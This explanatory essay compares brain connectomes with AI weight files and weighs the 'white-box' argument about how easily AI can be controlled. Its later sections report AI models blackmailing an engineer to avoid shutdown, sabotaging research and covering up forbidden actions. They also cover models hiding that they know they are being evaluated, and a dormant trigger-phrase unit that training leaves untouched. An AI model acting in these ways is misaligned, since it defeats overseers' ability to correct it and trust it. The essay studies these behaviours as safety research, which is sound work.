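With $w = 3$, $b = -1$, $v = 4$ and an input of 2, the unit's output is 5 and it contributes 20 to the next unit. Doubling $w$ and $b$ and halving $v$ gives an output of 10 and the same contribution of 20. These changes introduce no rounding errors unless a number becomes too large or small for the format, because doubling or halving a binary floating-point number changes only its exponent.

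Smooth activation functions such as SiLU don't allow this change, but transformers allow others. In the attention formula, doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves every product $q_i \cdot k_j$ unchanged. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the function unchanged in exact arithmetic. A layer of 128 units has about $4 \times 10^{215}$ possible orders.

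These files produce the same network outputs, but some intermediate states differ. The unit in the example outputs 5 with one file and 10 with the other. Each weight file determines both the network's outputs and its intermediate states, so it still meets the stricter definition of a full specification.

A connectome has the opposite problem, because one map is compatible with many functions. To compare records, let $F(R)$ be the set of functions compatible with a record $R$, given a stated interpreter. If $F(R)$ contains exactly one function, the record determines what the system computes. One record is closer to a full specification than another if its set of functions is a proper subset of the other's.

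In the circuit where neuron A makes 10 synapses onto C and neuron B makes 5, the synapse counts are compatible with all four functions in the earlier table. Adding that B excites C narrows these four to three, and adding C's threshold narrows them to one, so each addition brings the record closer to a full specification.

This definition lets us rank two records of the same system, but not a worm's connectome against a chatbot's weights, because the two systems have different inputs and outputs. We can still ask whether each record, combined with a suitable interpreter, is consistent with one function or many. The chatbot's weights and code are consistent with only one.

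Even if we accept the single-voltage equation as the rule for interpreting the worm's connectome, the connectome does not specify most of the equation's constants, so it is compatible with many functions.

### What brain tissue contains and a weight file omits

A weight file fixes what a network computes, but it leaves out the code that trained the network, the objective (the score that training was meant to improve) and the training data. Brain tissue, however, physically contains the circuits that guide its learning. Someone who wants to know how a system came to behave as it does might therefore consider a weight file less informative than brain tissue.

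This objection draws on the work of Adam Marblestone, head of the non-profit Convergent Research. His Asterisk essay, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, builds on AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's theory that the brain has two parts. A learning subsystem, including the cortex, starts out rather like an untrained network. A steering subsystem, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the reward signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

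These signals can be elaborate in songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised version. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird's brain therefore contains something like a training objective and a rule for when to apply it.

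Marblestone acknowledges that Byrnes' theory is far from validated in its details. An unusually large share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built many specialised signals there. This is evidence for the theory, but it doesn't show what the cells do.

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why a perfect map of the brain would help, when AI researchers can read every weight and still struggle to explain why language models are intelligent. Marblestone replied that researchers can usefully describe these models by their architecture, learning rule, initial weights and training data, and that he would like to describe the brain in the same terms. Patel objected that researchers know these things because they built the networks,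 not because they found them in the weights.

Patel's objection is right about the weight file. If a developer keeps the training data secret, someone who downloads the model can run it but cannot repeat its training. But the comparison with brain tissue is between a physical object and a record. A fairer counterpart to the tissue would be everything the developer has, including the training code and the computers that run it. Brain tissue doesn't contain its full training data either, since the animal's experiences survive only as the traces they left.

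Neuroscientists' records capture much less than the tissue contains. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a funding proposal published by the US think tank IFP, Marblestone and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio write that no mammal's full reward circuitry has yet been mapped. Existing maps of mammalian cortex leave out the deep structures where much of that circuitry lies. Marblestone and Payne propose spending $150 million over five years to map five small mammalian brains, including those of a prairie vole and a naked mole-rat, partly to compare the circuits behind different social instincts.

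The fly's map includes its dopamine neurons. According to Asterisk, about 20 kinds send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. But their wiring doesn't show how much a burst of dopamine changes a synapse. When Patel asked how a connectome would reveal the learning algorithm, Marblestone conceded that, for researchers who want to simulate everything from the bottom up, "it kind of just doesn't". He expects a connectome to be more useful for choosing among algorithms that AI researchers have already proposed, because each candidate would have to fit an enormous number of observed connections.

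Recomputing a typical chatbot's answer doesn't require its training code, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. A brain keeps learning, so a record that predicted its activity for more than a short time would have to include the rules by which its synapses change. An AI that kept training during use would also need its learning rules recorded, because its weight file would be a full specification only until the next update.

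A transformer also keeps its weights separate from its state, but in a brain the boundary is unclear. Patel asked whether brains have an equivalent of the keys and values that a transformer stores as it processes text. Marblestone didn't know, but suggested that synapses might hold short-term information while also undergoing slower, lasting changes. If so, even a perfect measurement of every synapse would mix long-term knowledge with traces of what the animal had just been doing.

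Brains also lack anything like a random seed. Marblestone points out that neurons are naturally random, while a computer needs a random number generator. An engineer can record the seed and reproduce a chatbot's output if the arithmetic is the same, but there is no comparable record of why a synapse released a vesicle one time and not another.

A full specification of a brain might be shorter than a list of all its molecules. Marblestone suspects that much of the machinery inside a neuron just carries out changes that would be easy to program. For example, rescaling all of a neuron's incoming weights takes little code, but a cell may have to send a signal to its nucleus and back to its synapses to do it. A possible exception is in the cerebellum, where some cells seem to store the delay between two events in the cell body. A model with only the connections and their strengths would omit that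 delay.

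## What is left of an artificial network when only its wiring is kept

Nobody can yet add all the missing strengths and time constants to a connectome, but it is easy to reduce a weight file to the kind of information a connectome contains. Doing this to an ordinary artificial network leaves almost nothing.

### A layer with every connection

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a realistic size for a language model, has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. Training leaves practically none of them at exactly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as "almost all nonzero" even in models that use only part of the network for each token. A wiring diagram of the layer would therefore show every input connected to every output. A programmer could draw the same diagram from the architecture before training began,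 so nobody could tell from it whether the layer had been trained.

Wiring is more informative when some of the possible connections are missing. If a share $p$ of them exist, and we know nothing in advance about which ones, a list of them contains at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per possible connection. This is 0 when every connection exists and reaches its maximum of 1 when half of them do. If only one in 1,000 exists, the layer has about 16,800 connections and its wiring contains about 191,000 bits, or 11 per connection. That is not far below the 16 bits that developers commonly use to store a weight.

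### Choosing connections without training weights

These bits could still have little to do with what the network computes. In 2019 several groups tested how much of a network's computation can come from its wiring by choosing the connections without training the weights.

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) called a successful choice of connections a "supermask". In the best version, every weight in a layer had the same size and a random sign, and never changed. Each connection had an adjustable probability of being present. At each step, a program drew a set of connections from these probabilities, scaled up the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones, and adjusted the probabilities to reduce the error. The resulting network classified 98.0% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. On small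 colour photographs in ten categories, the best supermask for a larger network scored 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for trained weights.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a much harder photo collection. They gave each connection a score, kept the highest-scoring connections in each layer, and trained only the scores. A dropped connection could return if its score rose. They kept 30% of the connections in a large network called Wide ResNet-50, again with weights of one size per layer and random signs. It classified 73.3% of the images correctly, the same as ResNet-34, a smaller network with trained weights. With trained weights, Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. In smaller tests, the method worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the connections, where there are the most combinations to choose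 from. As the share approached 100%, the output became random, as one would expect from a dense layer with random weights.

These masks work only with the weights they were chosen for. Suppose a unit has four inputs with fixed weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Keeping only the first and third connections makes it compute $x_1 - x_3$. If the weights were +1, −1, +1 and −1, the same mask would give $x_1 + x_3$. Someone with only the wiring diagram could not tell which the unit computes. Zhou and colleagues note that a mask and a random seed are enough to rebuild their network, because the seed regenerates the signs.

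### Networks that tolerate almost any weight

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, looked for wiring that would work without a particular set of weights. They started with very small networks and changed them at random by adding a unit or a connection, or by changing a unit's activation function. To test a network, they gave all its connections the same weight and ran the task with six values of that weight, from −2 to 2. The networks with the best average scores and the fewest connections became the starting point for the next round.

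The table shows the average scores of the best networks on three simulated control tasks.

| Task | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Separately trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Walk on two legs | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Drive a racing car | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |

A conventional network scored 7 on the pole task with a random shared weight, but 918 after training. On handwritten digits, the method produced a network that was 82.0% accurate on average with a random shared weight, 91.9% with the best shared weight and 94.2% after training.

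The wiring clearly does much of the work here, but the networks fail when each connection has its own random weight. Gaier and Ha conclude that the size of the weights is not critical, while consistency, especially of sign, is. The pole network shows why. It keeps the cart on its track partly through units that reverse the sign of their input. If a signal $x$ passes through a connection of weight $w$, a reversing unit and another connection of weight $w$, the result is

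$$w \times (-1) \times w \times x = -w^2x$$

This always opposes $x$, whether $w$ is positive or negative. With two independent random weights, it would have the wrong sign half the time.

The reversal is part of the unit's activation function. Gaier and Ha's search chose this function separately for each unit from a list that also included steps, sines and bell curves. A diagram showing only connections would leave out that function, much as a connectome leaves out how each neuron responds to its inputs.

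### What signs add to sparse wiring

*Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) later tested which part of a trained sparse network is most useful as a starting point for training again. The researchers trained an image classifier while removing 90% of its connections, then trained new networks that kept the remaining connections but only some information about their weights.

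| Starting point for the new network | Accuracy on ImageNet after training |
|---|---|
| Trained wiring and signs, random sizes | 74.88% |
| Trained wiring and sizes, random signs | 70.94% |
| Trained wiring, random signs and sizes | 70.6% |

The original network scored 74.68%, so the wiring and signs together were enough to recover its accuracy. The sizes helped little without the signs. This is discouraging for connectomics, because synapse counts give a rough idea of size but not sign. But all these networks were then trained on the full set of images, so the figures don't show what any of them could have computed before that training.

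Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, similarly found that a network with the right wiring and signs, but otherwise random weights, can be trained to nearly the accuracy of a dense one. Some earlier work had found that signs didn't help much, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the numbers that rescale signals between layers. These numbers are almost always positive, so their signs contain no useful information and their sizes matter more. The researchers therefore trained their original network to work with both the trained and the starting values of these numbers.

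It is less clear how training arrives at the right signs. Gadhikar and colleagues found that about half of the signs in their sparse networks changed during training, mostly early on. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026), which studies a method that alternates between dense and sparse training, likewise finds that the signs of most surviving weights settle early and that later corrections occur mainly in the dense phases. But *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) finds that in ordinary dense training, most weights keep their random initial signs, and that the signs in several trained networks are almost indistinguishable from coin flips.

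This means that if some signs in a dense network were missing, the others would be little help in guessing them. The signs still matter, because training adjusts the sizes of the weights to suit them. Biologists can infer missing signs more easily, because a neuron's transmitter often indicates the sign of most of its outgoing connections.

### Language models with three possible weights

Signs and wiring can also support a capable language model. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters whose main weight tables contain only −1, 0 and 1. During training, the program kept a more precise copy of each weight, adjusted it in small steps, and rounded it to one of the three values whenever it ran the network. After training on 4 trillion tokens, the model averaged 54.19 across 16 tests, compared with 55.23 for Qwen2.5 1.5B,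 the best of five ordinary models of similar size.

Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 models with three-valued weights and found that 30% to 51% of the weights were zero. They propose storing such a model as a map of which weights are non-zero, followed by a sign for each non-zero weight. This is essentially a wiring diagram with signs, and together with some scaling factors and the code, it specifies the weights completely.

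Without the signs of the weights, the wiring would specify very little. In BitNet, 42% of the weights are zero. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer with the same share of zeros would have 9.7 million connections and $2^{9{,}700{,}000}$ possible patterns of signs. The seven worm neurons that Rakowski and Karbowski modelled had $2^{38}$ possible patterns.

### Removing the values after training

BitNet works because its training took the limit into account. An ordinary model does much worse when a similar limit is imposed after training. *All for 1-Bit* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of rounding each weight of the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3-8B to one of two values, which keeps little more than its sign. The model's average score on a set of tests falls from 72.51 to 25.82. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rises from 6.14 to 2.57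 million. The rounded model therefore predicts text much worse than a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000.

Some conversion methods lose less. One that Zhao and colleagues tested kept the score at 55.35 but needed 3.25 bits per weight. Their own method stays within one bit per weight by replacing each table with the product of two tables of signs, then adjusting some scaling factors until the output resembles the original model's. Both methods use the original weights to decide what to keep, so someone who has only the stripped record can't use them.

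A network performs better with limited weight values if it has had a chance to adapt to the limit during training. Ma and colleagues' model, BitNet, averaged 60.68 on 11 tests. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which other developers had converted to three values after training, averaged 50.76 and 49.75. An ordinary model can also be trained further under the limit. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this preserved fairly good performance, while two methods without further training left small models "nearly unusable".

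### Transformers with very few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with sparse wiring to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number that could remain. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These parts had about a sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of dense models that predicted code equally well.

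One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, and the circuit for it has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention operation uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the model's prediction. Both units respond to the same two marks, so a diagram without signs might not distinguish them.

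One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging the signal from opening brackets over the whole text and comparing the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and found that such lists did make the model choose the wrong ending. They could not have predicted this from the connections alone, without the sizes of the weights.

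Sparse wiring makes a network easier to understand, even though the wiring doesn't specify what the network computes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

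### Which of these a brain resembles

A connectome always leaves out the strengths of the connections. This matters less if evolution selected wiring that works with a wide range of strengths, as Gaier and Ha's search did, and more if development and learning tuned the strengths to one another, as training does in LLaMA.

Some reasons favour the first possibility. The fly's connectome is sparser than Gao and colleagues' models, with only about one in 7,000 possible connections present. Many animals also behave competently with almost no practice. Gaier and Ha give the example of ducks, which can swim and feed themselves shortly after hatching. But innate behaviour need not depend on wiring alone, since genes also influence which receptors and ion channels a neuron makes, and so how strong its connections are.

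Learning in the fly's memory centre seems to work by changing synaptic strengths, which suggests that strengths matter as well as wiring. The visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues could still predict neurons' preferences for light or dark when its constants were random, but not their preferences for directions of motion.

A brain is therefore probably more like the selected networks than like a dense network without its weight values, especially in circuits for innate behaviour. This is only somewhat encouraging for someone working from a connectome, because the selected networks also needed the right signs, and Gaier and Ha's needed the right activation function for each unit.

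To settle the matter, biologists would have to measure the strengths of the same connections in many animals that behave alike. If the strengths varied widely and independently, the behaviour could not depend on their exact values. If they rose and fell together, or if a change in one compensated for a change in another, the behaviour could depend on a relationship between strengths that wiring diagrams omit. Ion-channel conductances are known to differ between individual crustaceans, but this doesn't distinguish the two cases, because some of the differences may compensate for others. A more direct test would be to alter the strengths of individual synapses at random in a living animal and see which behaviours survive.

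## What full access to weights does and does not show

Altering individual synapses in a living animal is very hard, but anyone with an artificial network's weights can change any of them in seconds. Some people cite the worm's connectome to argue that access to an AI's weights achieves little. Others argue that such access lets developers shape AI systems far more reliably than parents can shape children.

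### The argument from the worm

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Biologists have had the worm's complete connectome since 1986.
2. Nobody has emulated the worm, meaning reproduced its nervous system in a computer so that it behaves as the animal would, and nobody understands how it works.
3. An AI's weights are its connectome.
4. Therefore, having an AI's weights does little to help anyone understand or control it.

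The date is right, and so is the claim that nobody has emulated the worm. The claim that nobody understands its nervous system is an exaggeration, since Chalfie worked out much of the touch circuit. The serious mistake is equating an AI's weights with a connectome, and Jeff Kaufman's blog posts about attempts to simulate the worm help explain why.

*Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (Kaufman, 2011) describes a simulated nematode from Hiroshima University that backed away when researchers poked its head. The researchers knew which neurons connect but not how strongly, so they used machine learning to find weights that produced the right movement, a step Kaufman calls "kind of cheating". As with the lobster's stomach circuit, other values might have worked just as well.

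The post also quotes David Dalrymple, who was then trying to simulate the worm at MIT and expected to finish in two or three years. Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed, leaving only the wires. Recovering the missing information would require stimulating individual neurons thousands of times and recording the effects, much as Randi and colleagues later did.

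Three years later, news reports announced that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind to a computer. Kaufman replied in *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* (2014) that nobody had found a way to read the missing weights and thresholds from a real worm. The robot behind the reports seemed to use a weight of +1 for every excitatory connection and −1 for every inhibitory one.

Dalrymple's project had stalled by then, and Dalrymple wrote that a million dollars of initial funding would have kept it going. Progress since 1986 has therefore been slow partly because little money and effort went into the problem, and not only because information was missing. This makes the worm a weaker precedent for AI.

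Kaufman proposes a test for whether someone has uploaded a worm. Experimenters would train two groups of worms to respond to a stimulus in opposite ways, then scan and simulate both groups. Each simulated worm should respond as its original did and be able to learn in a similar way. A simulation based on synapse counts would probably fail, because worms can learn without growing new connections.

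Copying a language model's weights preserves what it has learned. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to answer a question with "yes" and another to answer it with "no", then moves both weight files to a different computer. With the same code and settings, the new copies will answer as the originals did, apart from occasional rounding effects. They can also learn as the originals did if the developer supplies the training code.

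Nobody has ever had a worm connectome with every sign, strength and threshold filled in. So if a defender of the argument replaces the faulty premise with a better one, that an AI's weights are like such a connectome, the worm is no longer evidence for the conclusion.

We also can't learn from the worm whether a complete record would lead to understanding. Testing this requires a system in which every part is recorded, preferably one that engineers already understand, so that we can check the answers.

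### A chip with nothing missing

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers and game consoles. They used a simulation that other people had reconstructed from microscope photographs of the chip's transistors and wires. The simulation ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they could record the state of all 3,510 transistors at every step. They therefore had a full specification of the chip.

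Jonas and Kording treated a microprocessor as a brain and the three games it ran as its behaviours, then applied standard methods from neuroscience. One was the lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain and see which abilities disappear. For their version, they disabled one transistor at a time. Many lesions had no effect and many others stopped all three games, but some stopped only one.

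A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong helps to carry out some basic operation that the other two games happen not to need. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn, as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to particular images. They found some, although these transistors have no special role in producing the picture. Other analyses recovered minor facts, such as the presence of a clock signal that keeps the chip in step. None revealed how the chip stores numbers, adds them and works through a program, which is what an engineer would want to know.

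These methods might work worse on a chip than on a brain, partly because a chip has a central clock and uses the same few circuits for almost every task. The result still shows that perfect data is not enough to make the methods succeed, but it doesn't prove that they fail on brains.

Lillicrap and Kording contrast a network's short code with its millions of trained weights. They suggest that neuroscientists might make more progress by studying how brains develop and learn than by cataloguing the result.

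This is good advice for explaining why networks trained on photographs can recognise dogs, but it is less helpful for explaining why one network mistook a particular muffin for a dog. The same code trained on slightly different photographs could produce a network that classifies the muffin correctly. People who worry about AI safety often ask this more specific kind of question.

### Interventions and gradients

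The chip study made little use of what full access allows. Apart from disabling transistors, Jonas and Kording mostly recorded the chip's activity and looked for patterns. They could also have set any transistor to any state, restarted the chip from exactly the same point and compared the results. If they had set two groups of eight wires to represent 3 and 5, and then found the pattern for 8 on another group, they would have been close to finding the part of the chip that adds.

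In an artificial network, a researcher can copy a single activation from one run into another, hold every other number fixed, and see whether the output changes. In the same kind of experiment on an animal, biologists can rarely hold anything else fixed, and the animal may have changed by the time they repeat it.

But a researcher still needs some idea of what to change. Suppose two units each add 5 to a total, and the next unit responds if the total exceeds 4. It still responds when either one is switched off, so each looks unnecessary, but it stops responding when both are off. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs to try, and some functions might depend on larger groups. Similarly, only someone who suspects that the chip does arithmetic in binary would think to try the experiment with 3 and 5.

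Access to the weights also makes gradients available. A gradient lists, for every weight, how much a small change in it would change some chosen score. Consider the unit from earlier, which has an input of $x = 2$, a weight in of $w = 3$, a bias of $b = -1$ and a weight out of $v = 4$. Its contribution is

$$y = v\,f(wx+b) = 4 \times 5 = 20$$

If the right answer is 18, we can measure the error as $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-18)^2 = 2$. The gradient of the error is then

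$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (y-18)\,v\,x = 16, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (y-18)\,v = 8, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (y-18)\,f(wx+b) = 10$$

Subtracting a thousandth of each value from the corresponding weight or bias gives $w = 2.984$, $b = -1.008$ and $v = 3.99$, and the output falls from 20 to about 19.8. Repeating such steps is gradient descent, the standard way to train a network. A method called backpropagation calculates the gradient for billions of weights together, using about as much computation as running the network a few times. By contrast, a scientist who could test one synapse per second would need about three million years to test the 100 trillion in a human brain.

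This calculation can be done without knowing what the unit is for, so gradient descent can change a network's behaviour even when nobody understands the network. This is the main idea behind the optimistic argument.

### The white-box argument

Nora Belrose set out this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) and repeated it later that year with Quintin Pope in an essay called *AI is easy to control*. It goes roughly like this:

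1. Human brains are black boxes. We cannot observe most of their activity, and we don't know the strength of each synapse.
2. AI systems are white boxes, because we can read and change everything inside them at almost no cost.
3. With this access, gradient descent can directly alter whatever inside the system leads to bad behaviour.
4. Therefore, we can shape AI systems much more reliably than we can shape people.

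Belrose points out that we have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments to shape people's behaviour, and that children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want. If we could observe and modify everything in a brain, we could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce the behaviour we want. Belrose and Pope concluded that the risk of human extinction from AI is only about 1%.

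The claim about access is hard to dispute, at least as it applies to a developer who has the weights. A common reply is that having a billion unlabelled numbers does not amount to knowledge. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* says there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them, and argues that slow progress in interpretability (research into how trained networks work) undermines the hope that comes from having them.

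In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes tried to separate the points of agreement from the dispute. First, anyone training a language model can view all of its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on them, which nobody can do even for a mouse's brain. Second, if a model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it doesn't output "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches to the left in thin air could probably find the reason fairly quickly.

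Byrnes suggests that everyone stop using the terms "black box" and "white box", partly because different fields use them differently. A language model can be called a white box because its owner can read and edit it, or a black box because its owner can't explain it. Byrnes adds that neither fact alone is enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

In a comment on Byrnes' post, Kaj Sotala doubted that explanations would take decades. Sotala expected researchers to have fairly rigorous tools for such questions in under ten years, as long as developers didn't switch to completely different kinds of model.

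The reply about unlabelled numbers is correct but doesn't address all of Belrose's argument. Belrose claims only that developers can shape their models, not that they understand them, and gradient descent doesn't require understanding. So the more important question is whether gradient descent reliably produces the behaviour developers want.

### What a gradient can miss

Belrose writes that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick", because its calculation includes everything the network computes. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost surely make such planning less likely, since it wouldn't help the AI get good ratings from people.

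A gradient reflects every active part of the network, but only for the inputs used in training. Suppose a unit contributes $v\,f(wt+b)$ to a network's output, with $v = 5$, $w = 2$ and $b = -1$, where $f$ turns negative totals into zero and leaves others unchanged. Let $t$ be 1 if the text contains a rare phrase and 0 otherwise. If the phrase never appears in training, the unit's total is always −1 and its output is zero. Slightly changing $v$, $w$ or $b$ would not change that output, so the gradient for each is zero. Training on such texts therefore leaves the unit unchanged, and it will contribute 5 when the phrase does appear.

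Belrose answers that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, so it should rarely produce machinery that serves no purpose. This may well be true, but it is a claim about which networks training tends to find, and read and write access to the weights doesn't guarantee it.

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to choose the score. In another comment on Byrnes' post, Sam Marks agrees that access to the weights is a real advantage but worries about the difference between what human evaluators want and what looks good to them. In one of his examples, people press a thumbs-up button whenever an answer makes them happy. If happiness and button presses always go together in training, a system that aims to make people happy gets the same score as one that aims for button presses. The gradient then does not favour the first system, and it may favour the second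 if people can be fooled.

The comparison with people has problems too. Belrose notes that most people turn out reasonably pro-social despite their parents' crude methods, and attributes this partly to an innate reward system that directly updates the brain's circuits. On this view, AI developers play the role of the reward system, with far better tools. Byrnes agrees that innate drives matter but gives evolution nearly all the credit. Byrnes finds the claim that we shape children into kind adults almost as absurd as the claim that we shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts.

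If Byrnes is right, parents' success is little evidence of how well crude methods work, because children already have the relevant drives. A developer starts with random weights and has to supply everything. Developers cannot copy the human drives, because nobody knows exactly what they are. The ratings people give when developers train a model reflect adult preferences, which Byrnes considers quite different from the innate drives that helped to produce them.

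Byrnes and Belrose also disagree about AI systems that keep learning while people use them. Byrnes argues that experiments on such a system would soon be out of date, because even reading the morning newspaper would change its weights. In a comment on Byrnes' post, Belrose replies that developers could let the system learn in various environments as part of the experiment, and could restore an earlier state. Saved copies would keep the experiments repeatable, but they wouldn't show what the system would become after a year of untested experiences, though experiments on people have the same limit.

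### How much researchers can now read

Interpretability has made considerable progress since *AI is easy to control* appeared in 2023. One important method is the attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of a network contribute to one output. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's collection of interpretability research, describes it as a way to trace the "step-by-step" computation behind a model's response to a single prompt.

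Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a more readable substitute for parts of the network. The substitute is made of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the output, and discard the small contributions.

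Jack Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and, together with features for capitals, led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step in reaching its answer. The experiment required write access.

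Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt and part of the mechanism. The readable substitute doesn't reproduce the original network exactly, so some of each computation remains unexplained, and the graphs don't show why attention links one token to another.

A success rate of a quarter is much better than one would expect if every explanation took decades, but much lower than that of an aircraft designer, who can expect to find the cause of nearly any fault. The researchers also chose which prompts to try, so the rate could be quite different for prompts that matter for safety.

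*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that explains activations in ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activations.

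Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although its output never mentioned this.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true or readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code or add plausible details that the original network never represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They also tested the descriptions on a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. AI agents with the descriptions were better than other agents at finding out what was wrong with the model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

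Even single units are sometimes useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected units by what activates them and what they add to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Changing the units' activity steered a model's behaviour about as well as specially trained methods did.

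None of this amounts to a complete explanation of a large model, and two leading teams no longer treat such an explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it can help solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 6 to 18 months.

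These decisions don't show that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency, including the need to find out why some AI systems have recently attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this than earlier Claude models. Inspecting a model's activations becomes more valuable as its written reasoning reveals less.

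Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the general lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Progress since 2023 makes Byrnes' figure of decades look too pessimistic for many questions about a single output, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and predict how it will behave in every situation.

### How well training shapes behaviour

The white-box argument requires only the ability to shape a model, and developers have a useful test case for that ability. Experiments Anthropic published in 2025 put language models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested various ways to stop this, mostly on older Claude models.

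They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. They then tested how often the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
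| Resisting them and reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The rate in the second row fell by only a third, which is surprising because every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very like the tests, and gradient descent adjusted the weights to make that behaviour more likely. Adding reasons for the behaviour helped much more.

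The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Answer quality was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

Training a model directly on cases like the tests also risked making it look much safer than it was to a developer who relied on those tests. The training lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the tests but did not improve results in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained without them.

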